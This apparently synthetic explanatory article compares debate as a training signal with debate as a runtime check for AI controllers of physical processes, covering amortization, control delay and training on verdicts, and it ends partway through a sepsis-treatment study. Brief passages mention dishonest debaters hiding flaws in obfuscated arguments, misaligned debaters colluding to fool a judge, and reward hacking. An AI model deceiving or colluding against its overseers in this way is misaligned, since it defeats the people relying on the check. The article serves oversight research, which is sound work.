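# Debate as a training signal or as a runtime check for AI controllers

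## Two places to put a debate in an AI control system

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI debaters argue for and against an answer or an action, and a judge, either a person or an AI model weaker than the debaters, decides who won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, introduced the idea. In most experiments since then, language models have argued about questions with written answers.

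An AI system that controls a physical process, such as a chemical reaction or the cooling of a building, raises the same problem of supervision, and debate could be used at two points. Developers can hold debates beforehand and use the verdicts to train the controller, or the control system can hold a debate on each action before carrying it out. The procedure is the same in both cases, but the demands on it are very different, mainly because the physical process continues during a runtime debate.

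### The control loop and its operator

A controller repeatedly observes a process through sensors, chooses an action and carries it out. A thermostat does this with one sensor and one switch. Google DeepMind (2018) described a much larger system for cooling Google's data centres. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would change energy use. The system chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that met a set of safety constraints, and the local control system verified those actions before implementing them.

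A controller's policy is the function that turns observations into an action. In AI controllers it is usually a neural network, and developers often train it by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions, typically in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that received higher rewards. So someone has to decide which actions deserve a high reward.

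That becomes difficult once the controller is better at the job than the people around it. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper. For others, such as making a robot do a backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise a good performance. For a third group, a person cannot tell good from bad even after watching. They give the example of the board game Go, where nobody much weaker than AlphaZero, a program that plays far above human level, can judge the quality of its moves. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adds that people may be unable to judge the system's own justification either.

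A plant operator could end up in that position. Processes respond slowly, and one variable disturbs another, so closing a valve slightly may prevent a temperature peak twenty minutes later or cause one, and the movement looks the same on the screen either way. After a fault, operators already have to interpret alarms, identify the likely cause, assess the available interventions and act before the process reaches a protective shutdown, according to *OperAItor* (2026), a study of AI agents in chemical plants. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) lists both good performance and operator acceptance as conditions of industrial use, and treats the difficulty as broader than explaining individual actions.

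### The 2018 protocol

In its simplest form the debate of Irving and colleagues has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The reward is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

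A debate can be about a proposed action instead of an answer. A machine that acts in the world, such as a robot, needs one debate per action, because it cannot work out its next action until it has taken the previous one. Human time is scarce, so Irving and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts and letting that model decide most debates.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice, the first debater, proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, rather than compare every merit of the two places. A hypothetical debate about a reactor could work the same way. Alice proposes leaving the coolant valve where it is, but Bob wants it opened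 further because the temperature is climbing. Alice replies that the feed pump has just slowed, so the heat will fall by itself. Bob then points to a flow meter that shows the pump back at full speed, which the judge can check without being able to run the reactor.

Irving and colleagues expect honest debaters to win. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A false answer needs supporting statements, at least one of which is also false, and the opponent can steer the argument towards that statement until the judge can see the error directly. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but a single path down it is evidence about the whole tree if a strong opponent chooses the path. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

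A mathematical version of this argument replaces the person with a judge that can do only a modest (polynomial) amount of computation. This judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking a proposed answer. If it referees an optimal debate instead, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, which is thought to be a far larger class. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

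One problem in that class is predicting where a process will be after many steps, which is close to what an overseer of a controller would want to know. Alice states the result at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the error, and they keep halving until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. An hour simulated in one-second steps would take about twelve halvings. This works only if the simulation is deterministic. If each step includes random noise, a dishonest debater can pick noise that looks plausible every time but leads to an end state that would almost never occur. Irving and colleagues left that problem open, and it matters for controllers because real plants are noisy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later introduced protocols that tolerate some randomness, provided the debaters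 can write out their reasoning in steps that a person could have checked.

All of this applies to optimal play, in which both debaters always make the best move available. Real systems only approximate it, and Irving and colleagues call their hope that near-optimal debaters will also be honest "far from a solid argument". Their one experiment, on images of handwritten digits, was encouraging but small. A weak image classifier that saw six randomly chosen pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images.

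Later theory found that a dishonest debater may be able to build an argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers the newest answer. In its protocol, Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob either contests one of them or shows that tiny errors in them could reverse her conclusion, in which case Alice loses. For example, a claim might count as true if most published papers support it. If Alice says that two-thirds do and the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie by checking one paper at random from her two-thirds. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 do, one misreported paper could reverse the result, and Bob wins by pointing that out.

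Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy, whatever the opponent does, for problems that break down stably in this sense. Control decisions may not qualify, because close to a temperature limit, a small error in one reading may change the right action.

### Training on verdicts, or waiting for them

In the training route, debates take place before deployment and their verdicts become rewards. The policy learns to propose actions it can defend against an opponent, and then it acts alone. Irving and colleagues intended this from the start, writing that a trained system can stop after step 2, where the debater states its answer.

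In a current example from language models, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a Gemini model at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. The same model played both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which attacked it, before a weaker judge model that stayed unchanged. The judge's vote was sampled eight times per debate. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that at deployment they keep only the solver's first response and discard the rest of the debate. This arrangement is known as amortization, because the compute-heavy deliberation happens in advance and a fast function reproduces its results.

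*LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes* (2026) describes a similar design for process control that doesn't use debate. A language model works out how a plant's variables relate to one another, and a compact numerical policy then makes every decision in the control loop. The language model's running time therefore doesn't add to the latency, the time between observing a state and acting on it.

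Even the definition of success for debate training limits what it can guarantee. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines a protocol as successful if, at every equilibrium of the game, the trained system answers correctly on almost all questions from a given distribution. For a controller, that means almost all states of the kind that came up in training.

In the runtime route, the debate serves as a runtime gate, which must approve each proposed action before the controller carries it out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also describe this use. After training, the debate still runs on each new problem, without human feedback, and the user trusts the first debater's output unless the second points out a flaw. The nearest example from a plant is in *OperAItor*, where a single language-model judge, with no opposing debaters, can examine a proposed intervention together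 with information about the process and accept or reject it. Control engineers also have an older kind of runtime gate, the safety filter, which replaces or corrects an action that it predicts will lead to an unsafe state. Any gate needs a fallback, the action that the controller takes when the gate rejects a proposal or has not yet returned a verdict.

Developers who use debate as a runtime check still need to train their models for it. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, told Filan (2021) that a single debate gives no particular reason to believe its outcome, because a win is evidence only if the opponent raised the relevant criticisms. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that debaters that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. They think the best way to use debate as a check is to train the models for it first and then sometimes run the full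 debate in deployment.

| | Training route | Runtime route |
|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | Many example states to debate; a judge reliable enough to supply rewards; a training run for the policy | A policy that proposes actions; debaters trained to find flaws; a reliable judge; a safe fallback |
| **During deployment** | The policy alone | The policy, the debaters and the judge, on every action; time to wait for the verdict |

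Developers can combine the two. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans to use AI-assisted oversight both to train the system and to monitor it afterwards.

### A running example

In a hypothetical plant, a controller cools a chemical reactor by setting a coolant valve once a second, or 86,400 times a day. Its policy computes each setting in 2 milliseconds, but a debate about one setting takes 40 seconds, including the verdict.

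Those 40 seconds add to the developers' training time but don't delay the reactor's operation if the debate is used only in training. If the debate runs as a runtime check, forty further decisions fall due before the verdict on the first one arrives. Other plants need decisions less often. Google's cooling system acted every five minutes, and the real industrial controller in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* acts every 180 seconds, so a 40-second debate would fit inside either loop.

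### Other things people call debate

Some researchers use debates only to explain decisions. In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, Kori, Rago and Toni (2025) have two agents argue for different labels to show why a classifier labelled an image as it did. One of their tests is faithfulness, which is whether the debate reflects what the classifier computed, so a faithful explanation of a wrong answer passes. An operator might well want such a debate about a valve setting, but it neither trains the policy nor delays the action.

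Debate can also help people make up their own minds. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards, while hearing from a single AI advocate brought no improvement. Weaker AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% in one setting, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, although that drop could be chance. The experiments didn't train any models, so they don't test either route. They are still a warning for both, because no person could judge 86,400 valve settings a day and an AI would have to judge most of them.

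The name "multi-agent debate" usually refers to a different method, in which several models compare answers, revise them and settle on one. The aim is a better answer, and the benefit may come mostly from the extra computation. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested this with 23 small language models and reports that conferring beat a single model by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics problems and by 6.6 on a general-knowledge test. The advantage disappeared when conferring was compared with a majority vote over nine independent answers, which used the same amount of computation. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a group of conferring models reached 90% accuracy and a single model reached 85%, but the group used 14.6 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Models that confer are not rewarded for exposing another model's mistake, so these results leave open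 whether a critic that is rewarded for doing so would catch a bad valve setting.

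## Time and computation: what a trained policy saves

In the hypothetical reactor plant, each debate takes 40 seconds. Training the policy on debates beforehand keeps that delay out of the control loop. How much this helps depends mainly on how quickly the plant changes. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the delay with debates, but control engineers have measured it with other slow methods of choosing an action, and their results are a useful guide.

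### Amortization and its gap

Many controllers choose actions by optimisation. For a state s (the current temperatures and flows, say) and a candidate action a, a cost function C(s, a) gives a number for how bad the result would be. The controller then searches for the action with the lowest cost:

best(s) = argmin over a of C(s, a)

"Argmin" means the value of *a* that makes the cost smallest. The controller starts the search again for every new state, even if it solved an almost identical problem a second earlier.

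Amortization replaces the search with a prediction. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) defines it with a cost function, a probability distribution over the states the system will meet, and a trainable function π(s) that maps each state directly to an action. Developers can compute best(s) for many states and train π by penalising the distance between π(s) and best(s), or they can skip the solutions and directly minimise the average cost of π's actions. The word generally means spreading out a cost, and Amos traces its use in optimisation to researchers in statistical inference. By Amos's definition, most policies in reinforcement learning are amortized controllers, although the people who train them seldom use the word.

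The savings can be very large. In an example from image modelling, Amos reports that a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 optimisation problems in 0.4 milliseconds. Solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

The prediction is rarely perfect, and the difference in cost is known as the amortization gap:

gap(s) = C(s, π(s)) − C(s, best(s))

The gap can't be negative, because no action has a lower cost than the best one. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (2020) estimated the gap for simulated walking and running robots by optimising the policy's action further at each step and measuring the improvement. Policies that refined their first guess a few times had smaller gaps on average than policies that produced an action in a single pass. Refinement is therefore a middle ground between a full search and a single prediction, but it requires the policy to evaluate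 the cost function while it is running.

### Approximate model predictive control

The best-understood case of amortization in process control is approximate model predictive control (MPC). At every step, a standard MPC controller uses a mathematical model of the process to search for the sequence of future actions with the lowest predicted cost that keeps the process within its limits. It carries out only the first action, takes new measurements and searches again. In approximate MPC, engineers run this search offline for many states, record the first action for each, and train a neural network to reproduce those actions.

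Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, used a neural network to approximate model predictive control (MPC) of a simulated chemical reactor. The controller reads four concentrations and sets the concentration of one ingredient in the feed. Across 16,000 decisions on the same laptop, the MPC solver averaged 20.73 milliseconds and the network 0.59, about 35 times faster. The slowest decision took 85.79 milliseconds with the solver and 1.85 with the network.

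They also proved a limit on how far the network's answer can be from the solver's. They checked after training that the two differ by at most 0.01 at every training state. Any state the reactor might reach is within 0.006 of a training state. Between those two states, the solver's answer can change by at most 3.15 times the distance, and the network's by at most 3.5 times. The total error is therefore at most 0.01 + (3.15 + 3.5) × 0.006, or about 0.05, which is a tenth of the permitted range of inputs. The errors they observed were far smaller, at most 0.0014 at the training states and 0.00086 over the 16,000 test decisions.

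The bound is useful because engineers can plan for it. Alsmeier and colleagues designed the original MPC to keep the reactor within its limits even if every action were off by 0.05, so the solver's safety and stability guarantees also apply to the network. The figure of 3.15 is a weak point, since they estimated it numerically at 10,000 states and the solver's answer could change faster between them. The proof also requires the nearby training state to lie in the same region of smooth behaviour as the new one, and dense sampling alone doesn't ensure that.

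Earlier work had weaker guarantees. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network that cut the average decision time for a simpler simulated reactor from 0.71 seconds to 3 milliseconds. They couldn't bound the network's error directly, so they tested it on 34,980 simulated runs and concluded, with 99% confidence, that the reactor would stay stable and within its limits from at least 99% of starting points. The offline work took roughly 500 hours on one computer. In *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2023) attribute part of that time to the use of neural networks, whose errors are hard to bound, so engineers have to alternate between training and testing. They instead interpolated between states for which they had already solved the control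 problem. On the 2018 reactor, this took 9 hours offline and less than 50 microseconds per decision.

The speed-up in the 2026 example made no difference to the control of the reactor. The reactor needs a new action only every 30 seconds, and the solver took at most 0.3% of that time, so both versions met the deadline. The network might still be worth having on much cheaper hardware. A speed-up changes the control only when the slower method misses its deadline, as it did in 2018 and in a more recent pendulum experiment.

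*An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver and a neural network to swing a pendulum upright from a rotating arm as fast as possible. The solver was supposed to deliver an action every 30 milliseconds but needed 114 on average and 733 at worst. The network always finished within a millisecond on a graphics processor, and it controlled a physical pendulum at 250 actions per second.

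| Process | Time between actions | Solver, average | Network, average | Solver on time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated reactor, Alsmeier and colleagues | 30 s | 20.73 ms | 0.59 ms | Yes |
| Simulated reactor, Hertneck and colleagues | 0.1 s | 710 ms | 3 ms | No |
| Pendulum, De Baecke and colleagues | 30 ms | 114 ms | 0.41 ms | No |

Power tools and lasers need actions even faster. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) reports that exact MPC consistently failed to finish within a 1-millisecond control cycle, while a network finished in time. In *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (2026), one search took about as long as 331 control intervals. The paper proposes amortizing the search, but even that would need faster hardware, because one network evaluation took 0.42 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and the control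 interval is 0.125 milliseconds.

Debates vary in length, so their average time can also hide overruns. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that an occasional overrun is enough to make a controller act on an outdated state. A plant that waits for debates would therefore have to allow for the longest one.

In the pendulum experiment, the network computed its actions faster than the solver but took longer to bring the pendulum to the target. Starting from 1,000 random positions in simulation, the network took a median of 1.62 seconds to reach the target and the solver took 1.35. Both succeeded from 91.5% of the positions, only the network from another 4.2%, and only the solver from 4.3%. Part of the difference in time may come from contradictory training data. If the solver swings left from one state and right from a nearly identical one,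 a network that minimises its squared error learns the average of the two actions, which swings the pendulum in neither direction. De Baecke and colleagues reduced this problem by giving more weight to examples that reached the target sooner.

### Why debates are harder to amortize

All these results rely on a cost function that a computer can evaluate, so engineers can calculate and compare the costs of the network's action and the solver's. A debate produces a judge's verdict instead of a calculated cost. If a trained policy chooses a valve setting that the judge in a fresh debate would reject, either the policy or the judge may be wrong.

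The error bound of Alsmeier and colleagues therefore doesn't carry over to debate. It uses the network's accuracy at the training states, which here would only measure agreement with the debate verdicts. It also requires a maximum rate at which the right answer changes from one state to the next. Near a temperature limit, a slightly different reading could reverse a verdict, and an inconsistent judge could reverse it even if the reading stayed the same. A policy that copies approved actions would also have the averaging problem. If one debate approves opening the valve and another approves closing it, the average is a setting that neither debate approved.

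Covering the state space is a further obstacle. The training set for the four-variable reactor contained 6,417,883 solved states. Debating that many states one after another, at 40 seconds each, would take about eight years. Parallel computing would shorten this, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. With just ten levels per variable, four variables give 10,000 combinations and twenty give 10^20. No developer will debate a plant's whole state space, so the policy has to generalise from a small sample, with no bound on its errors outside the training states.

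The statistical test from 2018 looks more promising, because it needs only a yes-or-no result on random samples. Developers could draw states at random, run the trained policy on each, hold a new debate about its action and count how often the judge upholds the action. With 34,980 debates, the measured rate would be within 0.9 percentage points of the true one with 99% confidence. The debates would take about 16 days in sequence, or less than half a day if 40 ran at once. The guarantee would cover only agreement with the judge, and only for states drawn in the same way. It would also apply to single decisions, whereas Hertneck and colleagues tested whole runs of the reactor.

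Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict verdicts, and that model would substitute for the missing formula. The policy could then minimise a predicted cost, and developers could measure its gap from the optimum. However, a policy with no gap would only be the best at optimising for the predicted verdicts, including where those predictions are wrong.

### Parallel debates give old verdicts

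Buying more computers would not remove the need for amortization in the hypothetical plant, because it would increase throughput (the number of verdicts per second) without reducing latency. Gating every action means starting a new debate each second while the previous 39 are still running. With 40 debates in parallel, one verdict arrives per second, which matches the plant's rate. But each verdict concerns a valve setting that the policy proposed 40 seconds earlier, for the conditions at that time.

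Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) studied this arrangement in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, using large neural networks to play video games that didn't pause for them. They ran several copies of a network with staggered starting times, and the number of copies they needed grew in proportion to the time one copy took to choose an action. In Tetris, networks with a million parameters or more played no better than chance when only one copy ran. Staggered copies did much better, even when the network had about a billion parameters.

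They also worked out what the extra copies can't fix. An agent in real time loses reward while it learns, while it is doing nothing because it is still computing, and because its actions reflect an old state. Enough copies eliminate the loss from doing nothing. In the worst case, the loss from old information grows at least in proportion to

1 − p^k

for each decision. Here k is the number of steps that pass during the computation, and p is the chance of the likeliest next state in the least predictable situation. If the environment is fully predictable, p is 1 and the delay costs nothing. If p is 0.99, a delay of 40 steps gives 1 − 0.99^40, or about 0.33. The games fitted this pattern. Delayed networks beat human scores in Krull, which is fairly predictable, but struggled to reach human level in Boxing, where the opponent moves very randomly.

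A plant is usually more predictable than a boxing opponent, but it becomes much less predictable during a fault, when a check on the controller's actions would be most valuable. In *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, Liotet (2023) proves the general rule that a longer delay lowers the best result any policy can achieve, and counts an agent's computing time as one source of delay. Liotet mentions that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, spent more than 30 seconds on its first move. The game limits each player's total time, but the slow start did no harm because AlphaGo had plenty left.

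Engineers can compensate for part of the delay. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends using the model to project the measured state forward to when the action will take effect, accounting for commands already sent. The debaters would then argue about the reactor's predicted state 40 seconds from now. Their verdict could be no better than that forecast, which would assume that 39 other actions still under debate will be taken. If a debate rejected one of them, the later debates would be based on an incorrect forecast.

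### How much delay a loop can tolerate

Late actions can lower performance or, worse, make a stable process oscillate. If a disturbance rises and falls regularly and the controller's push against it arrives half a cycle late, the push adds to the disturbance instead of opposing it. Engineers express lag as an angle, with a full cycle as 360 degrees, so the dangerous lag is 180 degrees.

Whether the disturbance then grows also depends on its size after one trip around the feedback loop. Slow disturbances usually come back amplified, which is how the controller corrects them strongly, and fast ones come back weakened. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which a disturbance comes back the same size. The phase margin is the additional lag the loop could take at that frequency before its total lag reaches 180 degrees.

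A pure delay leaves the size of a signal alone and adds lag. At a frequency ω, in radians per second, a delay of τ seconds adds ω × τ radians. The loop reaches its limit when the added lag at the crossover frequency equals the phase margin, so

longest tolerable delay = phase margin / crossover frequency

with the phase margin in radians. Suppose the reactor's temperature loop has a phase margin of 60 degrees, or 1.047 radians, and a crossover frequency of 0.1 radians per second, which corresponds to a cycle of about a minute. It can tolerate 1.047 / 0.1, or about 10.5 seconds. A 40-second debate would add 4 radians, or 229 degrees, almost four times the margin.

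The formula assumes a roughly linear loop with a single crossover frequency. A delay of 10.5 seconds already puts the loop on the edge of oscillating, so an engineer who wanted to keep half the margin could allow only about 5 seconds. Engineers could fit in a 40-second debate by retuning the loop to a crossover frequency below 0.026 radians per second, but the loop would then correct disturbances about four times more slowly, which may be unacceptable in a reactor that can overheat within a minute.

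*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, treats the models' running time in the same way. Du and Chan argue that control engineers' existing methods for analysing delays in communication networks apply directly to a slow language model. These methods would apply to a slow debate too.

### When training becomes cheaper

Even if a plant has time to wait for a debate, each debate uses compute. If the developers of the hypothetical plant hold 200,000 debates to train the policy, that is as many as gating every decision would require in 200,000 / 86,400 days, or about 2.3 days. From then on, the trained policy saves 86,400 debates a day. This estimate leaves out the compute for the training run itself, which would lengthen the 2.3 days, but a runtime gate also needs compute up front to train its debaters.

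The result depends on how often the plant needs a decision. Google's cooling system acted every five minutes, or 288 times a day. At that rate, the 200,000 debates used in training would be enough to gate every decision for 694 days. If the equipment changed so much that developers had to repeat the training every year, the runtime gate would always use fewer debates. But a company with a hundred identical cooling systems could use one training run for all of them, and after about a week that run would have taken fewer debates than gating every decision.

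Approximate MPC involves the same trade-off between offline and online computing. Alsmeier and colleagues computed 6.4 million solutions offline at 20.73 milliseconds each, which amounts to about 37 hours. The network saves roughly 20 milliseconds every 30 seconds, so the reactor would have to run for more than six years to recover that time. Hertneck and colleagues spent 500 hours offline, but their reactor needs an action every tenth of a second and the network saves 0.7 seconds of computing on each one, so it would recover the time in about three days.

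Developers can also reduce the initial computation by choosing training states carefully. De Baecke and colleagues had their network predict the time remaining until the pendulum reached its target. Along a good run this prediction should fall steadily, so they called the computationally intensive solver only around states where it didn't. They matched the results of a standard sampling method with less than half the data and about a third of the training time. Debate training would need a similar signal of where the policy is going wrong. Predicted time remaining wouldn't work for a process that has to hold a steady temperature, because such a process has no finishing time.

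### Faster runtime checks

A runtime check can take less than 40 seconds. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) reports measurements of a learned safety filter for a simulated robot arm. The filter uses a trained network to score each proposed action against a rule given in plain words, such as avoiding the wine bottle. The arm makes 20 movements a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each.

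When a proposed action failed the check, the filter could replace it in one of two ways. Direct switching used the action of a second network trained purely for safety. This took about 43 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent converting the camera images and text into a form the filter could use. The other generated 200 candidate actions and picked the acceptable one closest to the original proposal. This took about 220 milliseconds, more than four times the available time.

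The slower procedure often had a higher success rate. When the filter worked from camera images, the arm stacked three blocks correctly in 52% of trials with the slower procedure and in 33% with direct switching. But the simulator paused while the filter ran, which would not be possible with a physical robot. Tabbara and colleagues suggest training another network to output the closest safe action directly, which would move the filter's search from runtime to training.

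Both versions would fit easily into the hypothetical plant's one-second cycle. A 40-second debate takes about 180 times as long as the slower version. The speed also comes from amortization here, since training one filter took three to five days on a high-end graphics processor. The filter is therefore a second trained network guarding the first, and it can also make mistakes. In the experiments with camera images, the arm still hit objects it had been told to avoid in 46% of the grasping trials, down from 76% without a filter.

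### Debating setpoints instead of actions

Another way to make time for a debate is to debate something that changes slowly. Many controllers work towards a setpoint, a target such as a reactor temperature of 80 °C. The controller has to adjust a valve every second to stay close to the target, but the target may stay the same for hours, which leaves time to debate it.

Du and Chan organise their survey around a division of labour in which a language model supervises, adjusting targets, limits or controller settings every few seconds or minutes, while a fast conventional controller keeps the process stable in between. If the language model doesn't answer in time, the controller keeps using the last approved values. A debate that runs over time could use the same fallback, but it would be a poor one if a fault has made the old target dangerous.

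In the hypothetical plant, the policy could keep moving the valve every second while the debaters argued about the temperature target every ten minutes. That would require 144 debates a day instead of 86,400. Each would last 7% of the ten-minute interval, so one set of debaters could keep up. Training a policy would take 200,000 debates, and for almost four years the same number could check every change of target before it took effect. Targets may also be easier to judge, since an operator is more likely to have a sound opinion about a target temperature than about the valve position at a given second.

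The arrangement still needs some limit on how bad an approved target can be. Du and Chan state that if the fast loop withstands disturbances and the language model's errors are bounded with high probability, the whole system should stay near its intended state. The deviation should grow with the size of the errors and the time between decisions. They offer this as a design template, not a theorem, and call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem. Debate can't supply the error bound, just as it couldn't for approximate MPC. Engineers could supply one by allowing only targets within a range they have already shown the fast loop can handle.

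The debaters would also see much less of what the controller does. If the policy closes the coolant valve at the wrong moment, the reactor may overheat long before the next debate, even if the target temperature is sensible. Debating a plan with conditions, such as cutting the feed if the coolant flow drops below a certain level, would help somewhat. The policy that moves the valve, and any fast check on it, would still have to handle faults the plan doesn't cover.

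## Training a policy on the outcomes of debates

A debate produces a transcript and a verdict, which developers must turn into training data before either can change the policy. They can use the verdict as a reward, treat the winning and losing outputs as a preference pair, or train the policy to imitate the answers that debates arrived at. Researchers have tried all three methods on language models. The closest case to a control task is a study of drug doses for patients with sepsis.

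### Rewards, preference pairs and imitation

The most direct method is to use the verdict as a reward. The policy proposes several actions for the same state, a debate scores each one, and training makes the actions that scored above average more likely. Suppose the reactor policy samples four valve settings, which score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 based on the judge's votes. The average is 0.6, so training makes the 0.9 setting more likely and the 0.5 and 0.4 settings less likely.

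Training a policy on debate outcomes only helps if the debate makes the verdict more accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether it does on programming and visual logic problems, without training any debaters. A strong model proposed an answer, the same model criticised it, and a weaker model judged. In three of five pairings of models, judges gave better verdicts when they heard the critic as well as the proposer's defence. The other two pairings showed no measurable difference. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that judges endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Reducing this error is more useful than reducing rejections of good answers, because rewarding a wrong answer trains the policy to repeat it, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward.

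The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers of a controller could test for both conditions on simulated states with known outcomes before starting a training run. They might also save compute by stopping after one critique, since it brought most of the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

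A preference pair records only that one output did better than another in the same situation. Training then raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, built such pairs from branching debates about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Each time the debater in training had a turn, it wrote two speeches instead of one, and the debate continued separately from each. Two turns gave four endings and three pairs of speeches. The value r of a speech was the judge's average confidence in that debater's side over the endings the speech led to. The target for training was

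P(speech 1 is better) = σ(γ × (r₁ − r₂))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and γ was 7. If speech 1 led to an average confidence of 0.7 and speech 2 to 0.6, the target is σ(0.7), or about 67%. A bigger difference in confidence gives a stronger preference, which a plain win-or-lose label would miss.

After Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate, the judge chose the right answer 4 percentage points more often. Training models to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such gain. However, the debaters had to defend an assigned side. For a controller, the branches would have to be rival actions, and the policy would have to choose which one to defend.

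Imitation means training the policy to reproduce the answers that debates settle on, much as approximate MPC copies a solver. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, compared it with the alternatives on the same data. Their debates are cooperative, with no judge or opponent. Three copies of a small language model answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again, and the majority answer becomes the label. The results therefore concern how to learn from deliberation and don't show whether an opponent helps to find the truth.

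They trained four models, with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,500 questions from each of three mathematics collections and tested them on 500 others. The imitation method copied the majority's reasoning. Another method gave a reward of 1 for matching the majority answer, and two more contrasted the majority's reasoning with the minority's. The largest model, answering alone after training, had these accuracies:

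| Training method | MATH | GSM8K | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 57.9% | 29.7% |
| Imitation | 23.2% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Reward for matching the majority | 29.7% | 62.5% | 33.1% |
| Preference pairs | 46.0% | 77.4% | 51.2% |

Imitation was the weakest method overall. Preference pairs usually did best, although one model learned more from the simple reward on two of the three collections. Some of the improvement came from the models learning to finish their answers within the 256-token limit. On GSM8K, the smallest model's share of unreadable answers in debates fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. The gains persisted when Samanta and colleagues tested the models without the limit, so learning to finish in time can't explain all of the improvement.

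Training on the majority's answers worked about as well as training on the correct answers. That is encouraging for use in plants, where nobody has the correct answers, but Samanta and colleagues warn that the method may amplify biases the model already has. If three copies of the model had the same wrong idea about a reactor, they would agree with each other, and training would reinforce the idea.

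A debate's outcome is less reliable than a solver's answer, so a controller probably shouldn't just copy it. A reward or a preference pair at least gives the policy information about which alternatives did worse.

### The sepsis study

Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, trained a policy on debates about how to treat sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors have to decide repeatedly how much intravenous fluid to give and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each dose affects the patient's later condition, so treatment has the basic structure of a control problem, though it is much slower than cooling a reactor.

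The data came from the hospital records of 18,585 patients, with each stay divided into four-hour steps, 13 on average. At each step the policy takes 44 features as input, such as heart rate, blood acidity and age, and picks one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. Sukovic and Radanovic first trained a baseline policy on clinical results alone. It received 15 points if the patient survived and lost 15 if the patient died, with smaller adjustments for organ failure and for lactate, a blood marker of oxygen shortage.

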